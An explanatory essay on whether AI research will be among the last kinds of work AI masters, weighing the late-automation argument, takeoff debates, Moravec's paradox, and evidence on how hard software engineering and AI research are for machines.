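# Whether AI research is among the last tasks AI will master, and how hard software engineering is for it

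## The argument that AI research will be automated late

AI research is the work of improving artificial intelligence systems. It includes ideas for new methods, code, experiments, data, the long training runs that produce a finished model, and the interpretation of results. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Once AI systems do this research themselves, each generation can help produce a better one, which then does the research better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and much of the disagreement over how suddenly AI will change the world is about when it will begin.

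Some people expect AI research to be automated late. They argue that building AI is about the hardest mental work people do, so AI systems will learn it after most other jobs, and the world will have changed a great deal by then. Others expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over.

### What AI research consists of

Companies usually call AI research "AI R&D". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Much of the software engineering (designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs) happens in the design stage, where researchers write and debug code and assemble datasets. Choosing ideas and analysing results require research taste, which is skill in picking experiments worth running and interpreting their outcomes. Large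 training runs also require someone to watch a job that runs across many machines and step in when it starts to go wrong.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher includes analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's list has more specific tasks, such as spotting a fault in a training run and recovering the run.

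These tasks take up different amounts of a researcher's time. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports interviews from 2024 in which researchers described hypotheses and planning as vital, though planning seemed to occupy a fairly small part of a project. All of them expected engineering tasks to drive automation over the following five years. A system that wrote all the code could therefore take over much of a researcher's work while the researcher still directed the project.

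It matters what someone means by automating AI research. With assistance, a person does the task and AI speeds up parts of it. Under partial automation, AI systems do some tasks from start to finish and people do the others. Under full automation, no task needs a person. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5. At 2 ("assists"), a person still directs the work and reviews everything. At 4 ("leads"), the AI system does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

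*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates its team's own workflow on a different scale, with five levels. It puts experimentation and deployment at level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set. It puts the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where AI follows procedures that people have specified and people handle the exceptions. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own work, but they show how uneven automation can be within a single project. They also show why labour uplift, the number of times faster researchers work with AI than without it, should be measured separately from full automation, since uplift can grow while people still do the design work.

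The argument for late automation is about general agents, AI systems that carry out many kinds of multi-step task on their own. A chess program is not a general agent, because it was built for only one task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, describe a fully developed general agent as a "drop-in remote worker", a system that can replace a person in any job done at a computer.

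### Good's argument from 1965

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, presented the classic version of the idea of self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

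Good's conclusion follows almost entirely from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines, whether it learned that skill last or decades before translation and poetry. But the order affects when machines can begin designing better machines. If they learn machine design early, that loop can start long before anyone has an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense.

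Good expected that, before an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual feats would come from people and machines working in very close partnership. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. He once came close to a claim about the order in which machines would master skills. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) wrote that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both depend on the same deep problems of meaning. This ties programming to another hard skill, but his claim concerns giving instructions to a computer, and designing a better AI system involves much more than that.

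### The argument in five steps

The late-task argument fills the gap that Good left. A late task is one that AI masters only after it has mastered most other mental work people are paid for. The argument runs:

1. Programming AI systems is among the hardest cognitive tasks people do.
2. General agents master tasks roughly in order of difficulty.
3. So general agents will master AI research only after most other mental work.
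4. Algorithms have improved slowly and in small steps, so the first AI systems able to do AI research will add little to the pace.
5. So recursive self-improvement will start late and build up gradually, in a world that AI has already transformed.

Premise 2 has to be restricted to general agents, because engineers have often built systems that do one hard task superbly and nothing else, so a rule about difficulty would be false of AI systems at large. Even with that restriction, premise 3 follows only if "difficult" means the same thing throughout. It does not follow if programming AI is hard for people but agents learn tasks in order of how hard they are for machines. The argument also moves from programming to AI research as a whole. This matters less for an advocate of the argument, because research also requires ideas and judgement, which can only make the job harder to take over completely.

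The claim that self-improvement will come late rests on the ranking of tasks, while the claim that it will be gradual rests on the record of small steps. That record would support gradual self-improvement even if AI research turned out to be the first job that agents learned. Someone can consistently accept either claim and reject the other.

That record concerns algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let researchers reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is the physical computation multiplied by this gain, so a company with ten times the chips and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. To find better methods, researchers need both ideas and experiment compute, which is the computation they use to test ideas, not counting the final training run. If experiment compute is scarce, extra researchers, human or artificial,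 will spend part of their time waiting for it.

Equations can show how small contributions could lead to a slow start. Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a 2014 essay with later additions, considers two simplified cases. While people build AI, its intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. Once AI systems do the building, the growth rate is proportional to their current intelligence, dI/dt = kI, so intelligence grows exponentially. Tomasik warns that the constants matter, because an exponential with a small k can stay below a straight line for a long time.

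Adding his two terms together gives dI/dt = c + kI. How soon AI systems match the human contribution depends heavily on k. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1, k is 0.01 a year, and I starts at zero. AI systems then match the human contribution when I reaches 100, after about 69 years. People working alone would have raised I to 69 in that time. If k were ten times larger, AI systems would match the human contribution after about 7 years. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that k is small, at least at first.

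### Who has held it

In the 2010s most people who held this kind of view called it a soft takeoff, meaning that AI transforms society piece by piece, with many firms and sectors changing together. In a hard takeoff, a single system or project quickly becomes superintelligent on its own.

Tomasik leaned towards the soft version. He argued that almost all innovations in AI had come in tiny steps, and cited the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices. Tomasik also expected narrower systems to surpass people in one field after another before human-level AI arrived, and society to adapt with their help, so he thought it a mistake to picture human-level AI arriving in the present-day world. He quoted a forum commenter who made the same point about programming, that ordinary programmers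 would already have whatever could help a near-human AI write software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the hard takeoff, set out the gradual view as one of three in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out; if it is far above one, the reaction explodes; and if it is just above one, the reaction grows steadily. In the steady case, no single AI system would contribute more than a small fraction of progress in computer science, because the rest of the world economy is so much larger. Yudkowsky attributed this middle position to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. Even this gradual growth would be fast, since by Yudkowsky's account Hanson expected the world economy eventually to double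 every month to every year.

These writers argued far more from the pace of innovation and the size of the economy than from any ranking of tasks. More recent work does rank them. Erdil and colleagues expect AI to write code early but to take over the whole profession of software engineering much later, probably after it has taken over a large share of other office work. This is because a fully independent engineer must also understand a customer who has no clear specification, keep code maintainable for years, and avoid decisions that the team cannot undo. Developers can train an agent against a suite of tests, but grading these other skills automatically is much harder. Erdil and both colleagues work at Mechanize, which builds richer training environments for these skills, so they have a stake in the diagnosis, though it is a reasonable one. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad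 automation, not from R&D* extends the claim about order from software to research jobs in general.

Another argument for the same ranking does not depend on difficulty. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* opens with its writer's former belief that AI development would "obviously" be automated last, since an AI that could do it could then automate every other job. Strictly, this shows only that no other job would outlast AI development by much. It leaves open whether most jobs would be automated before AI development or in quick succession just after it, and the claim that the world will already be transformed when AI development is automated depends on the answer.

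### The opposite view

The post's writer had changed position, reasoning that present-day methods need large amounts of data, that people in other professions may be slow to hand theirs over to a system that will replace them, and that AI developers know their own field best and automate whatever they can of it. Taren's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* (2025) took up a similar remark, from a dinner on the nature of knowledge work, that AI companies are most familiar with the jobs of their own staff.

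Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He argued that because AI researchers work on computers, an intelligence explosion can happen without robots, even if robotics and laboratory biology are as hard to automate as sceptics expect.

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argued that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate its own work, AI research, and has little incentive to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. On this account, constant effort automates AI research gradually, while teachers and novelists see little change for some time and then a great deal at once.

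The most prominent statement so far is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because AI research is mainly digital, automating it would bring a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it themselves. It also has many clear measures of success, which makes much of it verifiable, meaning that a developer can check the results quickly and automatically, for example by running tests. An AI system can practise a verifiable task millions of times.

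These objections mostly accept that AI research is difficult. They dispute premise 2, that agents learn tasks in order of difficulty. If the order depends on data, effort and how quickly a system gets feedback on whether it was right, then AI can master a very hard job early. But some parts of AI research have fewer of these advantages than others. Paleka concedes that research involves taste and other intangibles that nobody really knows how to train for. Commercial pressure does not by itself supply a training signal, though it makes it likely that somebody will find one if it exists.

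### Late in order and late in years

Both views concern the order in which AI will master tasks, which doesn't determine when it will master any of them. Suppose AI masters twelve kinds of office work, one every two months, and AI research comes last. AI would then master it in two years. If AI research instead came first, but only after fifteen years of little progress, AI would master it thirteen years later than in the first case.

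The example also casts doubt on the last step of the argument, that the world will already be transformed when AI research is automated. In the two-year case, AI has mastered eleven kinds of work by month 22, but companies need time to adopt new tools and governments need longer to respond. When AI masters AI research, many offices might look much as they did at the start. The world will be transformed by then only if AI masters the other jobs first and enough time passes afterwards for this to have an effect.

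The soft-takeoff writers assumed there would be plenty of time. Tomasik put the chance of at least human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75%, barring major disasters, and expected partial versions to upend society repeatedly over decades. Forecasters now work with much shorter timelines. Many extrapolate an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations of recent trends in which AI systems carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If those are even roughly right, AI research could be the last kind of office work that AI masters, and AI could still master it before most employers have reorganised around the automation of other office work.

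## What makes programming AI hard

The argument that AI research will be among the last tasks AI masters starts from the claim that programming AI systems is among the hardest mental work people do. People who call this work hard may mean that few people can do it, that it takes many different skills, that the systems are too large and intricate for anyone to keep in mind, or that results arrive slowly and with a lot of noise. Another difficulty arises later, when an AI system has to improve something as capable as itself.

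AI researchers tend to rank their own work among the harder occupations to automate fully. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full report on Epoch AI's interviews, cites a survey in which they agreed more on this ranking than on timing. Their forecasts for automating their work ranged from years to centuries. They know the work best, but judging their own profession may have biased them.

### Rare skills and many skills

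Tomasik doubted that companies could quickly hire enough AI specialists if funding suddenly rose, because mathematically minded newcomers would need years of experience before they produced new insights. The skill is also rare because not everyone gets to practise it. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of the working day on faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely describe. Even talented people can't practise fixing these faults without access to a large cluster. Another interviewee had to work out how a chip was designed to write faster code for it.

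Rarity is therefore only weak evidence for the premise. If more universities had large clusters, more people could do the work, but it would be no easier. The lack of written descriptions may matter more, since AI systems learn largely from text. Both interviewees mentioned this lack as an obstacle to automation.

The range of skills AI research requires is better evidence of its difficulty. Tomasik quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, who argued that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, so an ambitious project needs specialists in many areas and a small group can't get far ahead in all of them. This makes AI research as a whole harder than any one specialist's job, but no single person does all of it. An AI system that matched one specialist would already be useful to a team, and a company could run copies of it alongside systems with other strengths.

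### Whether programming AI requires general intelligence

Some people go further and argue that programming AI takes every mental skill people have. Computer scientists informally call a task "AI-complete" if solving it would require general artificial intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class called NP, and mathematicians prove this by translating one problem into another. Nobody has such translations for AI-complete tasks, so people who call a task AI-complete are only stating a belief.

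That belief has often been wrong. Researchers once called computer vision and language understanding AI-complete. Tomasik cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that reading with a ten-year-old's comprehension is probably AI-complete. Language models now read at least that well, and reached that level before they could do most office jobs.

*Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (Baumann, 2017) predicted that AI systems would surpass people in one field after another rather than all at once. In a 2017 forum exchange, a commenter replied that people who expect a hard takeoff mostly believe that progress in AI comes from a single skill, "mathematics/programming". On this view, once AI becomes superhuman at software development, it will quickly become superhuman at everything else.

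The commenter found this obvious, but said that someone who rejected it would have to believe that software development contains hidden difficulties, such as understanding many different systems well enough to write specialised algorithms for them. Programming would then require general intelligence almost by definition. A second commenter accepted that objection and thought programming "efficiently and flexibly across problem domains" probably does require general intelligence.

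Another respondent argued that the best programmer in the world can't write a program that beats people at chess without understanding chess, or simulate matter at the atomic scale without understanding quantum physics. To cause an intelligence explosion, a computer would also have to understand intelligence, which includes creativity, memory, planning and social skills. The respondent therefore expected several waves of progress instead of a single takeoff.

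The chess example became less convincing five months later, when the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started from the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Its programmers had to know how to build a learning system, but not how to win at chess. Similarly, in much of AI research, people need some knowledge of a subject to measure whether a model has learned it, but far less than the model ends up with. Programming AI systems is therefore less demanding than programming well in every domain, and the case for calling it AI-complete is weaker than the second commenter supposed.

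If programming AI were AI-complete, premise 1 would be true, since no task could be harder in the relevant sense. But how long humans kept doing AI research after AI had taken over other jobs would still depend on how much less than general intelligence those jobs require.

### Large and intricate systems

Software engineers have an older argument that their work will always be hard. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, distinguished essential difficulties from accidental ones in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Essential difficulties lie in specifying, designing and testing the interlocking concepts that make up the software. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as an awkward programming language or a long wait for a machine. Brooks thought that past breakthroughs had removed mainly accidental difficulties. For example, high-level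 programming languages had made programmers at least five times as productive, by most observers' estimates, because they no longer had to think about the machine's bits and registers.

Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He reasoned that if accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, removing all of it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity would double if the share were one half, but a tenfold gain would require a share of nine-tenths. Brooks doubted that the accidental share was still that large.

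He also explained why the essential part is hard to simplify. Software has few repeated parts, because programmers turn any repetition into a subroutine. It has to fit arbitrary interfaces that other people designed, and its users keep wanting changes. It also has no natural shape in space, so nobody can draw it the way an architect draws a floor plan.

Tomasik used Brooks's claim to argue that an AI system was unlikely to reach superintelligence quickly through a few undiscovered insights. Brooks supports this only in part. He ruled out a tenfold gain from any single development, but expected disciplined work on many developments together to produce one. His arithmetic also assumes that people still do the essential work, so it limits the gain from a tool that only writes code but not from an AI system that also decides what to build. Brooks dismissed AI, but he was writing about speech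 recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists). His essay gives good reasons to think that software design is hard for people, but much weaker reasons to think that machines will learn it late.

Hanson, whom Tomasik cited for the view that architecture matters little, thinks success in most big systems comes from "getting lots of detail right". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he holds that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. He says academic subjects often reduce to a simple essence, while living organisms and industries progress through lots of little things, and he expects intelligence to resemble organisms and industries.

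If Hanson is right, improving AI takes a lot of work, but no one piece of it is necessarily very hard. A large workforce could make a thousand small improvements by trying each one and measuring its effect, and AI systems could eventually supply that workforce. So his view is a better argument for slow progress than for premise 1.

Perhaps people who have built large systems have a better sense of how hard AI is to program. In 2014 Tomasik charted people's views on hard and soft takeoff against their years in commercial software, eventually including 23 people. Those with more experience leaned towards a soft takeoff, with exceptions such as Richard Loosemore, who had written software professionally for 32 years and expected a rapid one.

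Tomasik admitted that the chart had weaknesses. He had put it together in a few hours and picked mainly people whose views he knew best. Some figures were guesses. For example, he cut Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft to about 20 because Gates had spent much of that time on business. He left out academic computer science because commercial experience could be counted more objectively, though he said it was less relevant. He also acknowledged that builders might be too close to their work to see the big picture. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, made the same point to him, saying that the Uber drivers he had asked weren't worried about self-driving cars.

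A survey of AI experts that Tomasik cited for comparison also leaned towards a soft takeoff. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years. But both the chart and the survey are about speed, so neither is much evidence of how hard AI research is.

### How short the core code is

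The core code of a language model is surprisingly short. In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, presents a 200-line program that trains a small GPT (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and generates text with it. The program is in plain Python and uses no outside software. Karpathy says of whatever it leaves out, "Everything else is just efficiency."

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project is a complete ChatGPT-style system in around 8,000 lines of code, including training code and a web page for conversations. Willison (2025) reports that four hours of training on a rented machine with eight H100 chips, at a cost of about $100, produces a model that can hold a conversation. Twelve hours produces one slightly better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

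These programs suggest that AI systems are simple enough for a person to understand, since a competent programmer can read 200 lines in an afternoon. Brooks's remark about repetition even favours the researcher here, because a language model stacks many layers of the same design and the code has to describe that design only once.

But short code can take a long time to write. Karpathy calls microgpt the result of a "decade-long obsession" with simplifying language models, and *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) describes the revisions that led to the final version. Much of AI researchers' work is also on efficiency, which he sets aside. And the code at a leading company is far longer. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. The intricacy of the code supports the premise for work at that scale,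 but hardly at all for small experiments.

### Slow and noisy results

Brooks counted slow turnaround among the accidental difficulties. When programmers had to hand in a job and wait for the result, they forgot the details of what they had been thinking. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer interactively, largely solved this problem. Long training runs have brought the wait back in AI research. Faster chips shorten a given run, but researchers often use them for bigger runs instead.

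Noise adds to the wait. Two runs of the same training code usually give slightly different results because the model starts from random values and sees the data in random order. Suppose the final loss (the model's prediction error) varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002, and a new method lowers it by 0.001 on average. With *n* runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is 0.002 × √(2/*n*). A researcher needs 32 runs of each method, or 64 in all, to bring that down to half of the 0.001 improvement. On one machine, this would take a little over five hours if each run took five minutes, but more than a year if each took a week.

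Researchers can't always avoid this by testing on small models. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that some new training methods fail on small models and work on large ones. Bugs make the results even harder to interpret. Another interviewee imagined an agent that tries a method from a paper and reports that it failed. The method might be bad, or the agent might have made a mistake. A third said that the worst bugs produce wrong results without an error message.

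A researcher may wait a week for a result and then not know whether to believe it. Slow and noisy results support premise 1 better than rarity or intricacy does, because they would hold back any researcher, human or artificial. Still, AI research is far from the worst case. A drug trial or a school reform can take years to produce a result, while many AI experiments finish within an hour and produce a numerical score.

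### Improving something as capable as oneself

Tomasik argues that improving an equal is usually harder than improving something far less intelligent than oneself, and human researchers have not yet had to face this difficulty in full. He compares present-day AI to a company that can copy the market leader's designs as it catches up. Once AI systems have to improve themselves, they will have nothing more intelligent to copy.

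This concerns a later stage than premise 1 does. It might slow self-improvement once that is under way, and so lower the constant *k* in Tomasik's growth equations, but it doesn't make today's AI research harder. It also matters less if improving a system doesn't require understanding it fully. Researchers already write a training procedure, run it and check whether the score went up, and they can tell from the score that a model has improved even if it is cleverer than they are. Tomasik's worry is stronger where no such score exists and someone has to judge the answers.

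### How the work divides

AI research consists of many tasks, some much easier than others. Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, four of whom had experience developing large language models at leading companies or in leading open-source projects. From their accounts, he classed writing prototype code, debugging and monitoring training runs as easier to automate, and high-level planning and analysing results as harder. He was unsure about detailed planning, improving the efficiency of code and organising training across many machines.

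All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One said that most AI jobs combine research and engineering "whether or not that's actually your title". This partly supports the reply that much of AI research is routine engineering. One participant told Owen that an AI system that could run a well-defined experiment would automate 60% of their time. By Brooks's arithmetic, if that time fell to zero and nothing else changed, they would work 2.5 times as fast, but the remaining 40% could still be among the hardest work there is.

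The interviewees' forecasts date from 2024 and are of little use now. One interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% within five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. The interviewees' descriptions of the work have remained more accurate.

Research teams already divide this work. According to the interviews, senior researchers often set the general direction, and junior ones turned it into experiments. Epoch AI's list of tasks divides the work further. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the list's six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It tried to be especially detailed about tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training run.

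Dividing the work lets an AI system take over some parts long before it can do them all, though the hardest part remains just as hard. However, according to Owen, researchers move back and forth between tasks, and may go back to form a new hypothesis when they get a strange result halfway through writing the code. One participant doubted that having AI write the code would help much with truly new work, because researchers find out which decisions the work involves by writing the code themselves. Epoch AI also warns that AI systems may one day make progress in ways quite unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

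### A small study, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new learning-rate schedule helps a small language model reach the same loss with less computation. The learning rate sets how much the model changes at each step of training. The study might go like this:

| Step | What the researcher does | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Picks this change out of many that might help | Rare skill, since choosing well takes research taste |
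| Plan the comparison | Sets the baseline, the score and the number of runs | Many skills, including statistics and knowledge of the hardware |
| Write the code | Changes a few lines | Very little here; intricacy in a large codebase |
| Debug | Finds out why the loss behaves oddly | Intricacy, especially if no error message appears |
| Run the experiment | Starts the runs and watches them | Very little with short runs; slow results and many skills on a large cluster |
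| Read the results | Decides whether the gain is real | Noisy results |
| Try a larger model | Repeats the comparison at greater cost | Slow and noisy results |

The difficulty of improving an equal doesn't come up at any step, because the small model is far less capable than the researcher.

Karpathy has built an agent that does much of this by itself. VentureBeat reports that the agent reads a training script, thinks of a change, edits the code and trains a model for a fixed time, typically five minutes. If the loss on held-out text falls, it keeps the change; otherwise it restores the earlier version. In one overnight run it completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Over two days on another model, it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that also helped larger models. Together, these changes cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level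 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%.

The transfer to larger models matters because a rule that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some lucky runs. Karpathy had made the job easier by giving the agent short runs and a single score. The agent still had to choose what to try, but it had time for about 680 attempts that led nowhere. A researcher whose runs each take a week might get ten attempts, and would need much better judgement in choosing them.

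## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines

Even if programming AI is among the hardest work people do, AI systems will learn it late only if premise 2 holds, that general agents master tasks roughly in order of difficulty. Computers did not follow that order from the start. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find very hard to do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which almost anyone can do. Computers could multiply such numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

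A multiplying machine isn't a general agent, so premise 2 doesn't strictly cover it, but the same reversal appears within a single language model. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett discussed an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had been trained on so many guides to the game that it could have told a stuck player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, but it took about 72 hours to get out itself. By then, language models were among the world's best competitive programmers.

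### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers can easily build machines that reason formally, but struggle to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. People have inherited such skill at both that they hardly notice the effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec, quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, called it "a new trick" that people haven't yet mastered, and said that it seems difficult only when people do it.

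Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimates the computation involved in arithmetic and vision. When people calculate by hand, tens of billions of neurons process about one digit a second. If the brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it could do a trillion a second. The retina, a light-sensitive layer two centimetres wide at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement in a million image regions about ten times a second. A robot's computer needs a few hundred instructions for each of these 10 million detections, or more than a billion instructions a second. For decades, the computers available to robot researchers managed about a million. They could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks but were at least a thousand times too slow to do the work of the retina.

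Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify what a brain knows, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and its ways of learning. Engineers who lack equally good learning methods can make up for it with more data. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task early if evolution did little to optimise people for it and if AI systems can train on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime.

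Differences between people give a clue to which tasks evolution has optimized them for. Erdil and Barnett point out that computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in computation and software to go from playing chess like a middling club player to playing like a world champion. People differ far less at sprinting, because evolution has already brought everyone close to the limit. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so they think of chess as hard and walking as easy.

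If this is right, the rarity of a skill is a reason to expect AI to learn it early, whereas advocates of the late-task argument treat rarity as evidence that AI will learn it late. In December 2024, Erdil expected software engineering and the abstract reasoning in AI research to be among the earlier tasks AI would take over.

Moravec's own ranking was slightly different. The web page *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces his 1997 picture of human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Social interaction looks out of place on the peaks now that chatbots converse fluently. Erdil's version fits this better, since language evolved recently and people have written a great deal of it down.

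The paradox has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers mostly work on tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Suppose there were 100 tasks of each of these four kinds. Across all 400 tasks, how hard a task is for people would not predict how hard it is for machines, but the 200 tasks that researchers find interesting would show a perfect inverse relationship.

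The essay also gives two reasons to doubt the evolutionary explanation. Abstract reasoning may depend on older abilities and the common sense they supply, which would explain why the reasoning programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks but failed in messier settings. And computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved greatly around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips.

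These objections also weaken premise 2, because nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks to show that machines learn them in the human order either. Erdil thinks difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are related, since brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. But even a moderate correlation across thousands of tasks would leave many exceptions, and the one task that the late-task argument is about could be among them.

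### A sense for code

If people find programming hard because evolution gave them no special machinery for it, perhaps engineers could build that machinery into an AI. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed a component that would process code the way the brain's visual cortex processes images.

A person reads a tic-tac-toe program line by line, works out what each line should do, and concludes from this that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code and reasons from an idea of what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex, a sensory system for code, would take in all the code at once, within the limits of its working memory. It would notice a missing safety check as immediately as people notice the edge of a knife, and it might also perceive larger features, such as how well a program divides into separate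 parts. Yudkowsky suggested building this perception by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones.

The codic cortex would only perceive code. A larger mind would form concepts from those perceptions and write the code. Yudkowsky later suggested that a mind with such a sense might program better than people while its general intelligence was still fairly primitive.

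Language models have confirmed part of this. A model processes all the code in its context together and can often find a missing check without running the program. Models also became much better at programming than their general competence would suggest, as the Pokémon experiment showed. But nobody designed a separate component for code. The same network that learned to discuss novels learned to program, mostly from examples that people had written, and it uses one set of weights for both reading and writing. Models still produce bugs even though they can take in a whole program at once, so coding agents run tests and fix what fails, much as human programmers do. Something like a codic cortex may have formed inside these networks during training, but if so, it came from data rather than the deliberate design Yudkowsky had in mind.

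### What makes a task learnable

AI systems learn a task more easily if they have many examples of it, if a computer can check the results, if they can repeat the task cheaply, and if the work is purely digital. It also helps if AI developers themselves want to automate it.

Automatic checking helps in two ways, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Developers can use the checks to train a model, and the model can use them while it works to find its mistakes and keep going. The second use seems to matter more. Performance falls a lot when an AI system can't easily check its own work, even if its developers can. It falls further, but by a smaller amount, when the developers can't easily check the work either.

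Training examples are most plentiful for work that people do in public. Erdil notes that software engineers far outnumber researchers, and that many engineers publish their code on sites such as GitHub. Erdil and colleagues compare today's shortage of examples of work at a computer to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough computing power.

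A model can practise a task many times when each attempt takes few resources and a failed one does no harm. It can play millions of games of chess, but developers can't usually afford to run a large experiment every time it practises choosing one. Digital work is easier to repeat because a program can be copied and restarted, while a broken engine has to go back to the workshop. This is one reason car repair and plumbing are poor candidates for early automation.

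Unlike the other factors, developers' interest isn't a property of the work, but it determines who pays for the examples and checks. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an industry that once stood out for seeking general intelligence and has since converged on coding and AI research.

Coding has all these advantages. Developers exploit the automatic checks through reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a good grade. AI companies can do this in simulated workplaces such as those that Mechanize builds. The process goes roughly like this:

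1. Developers train the model on code that people have written, so that it can solve at least some problems.
2. An engineer prepares a task, such as a program with a bug in it, and a set of tests that a correct repair should pass.
3. The model tries the task several times, reading files, changing code and running the program.
4. A computer runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a grade, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
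5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, making the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.
6. The developers repeat this with many other tasks.

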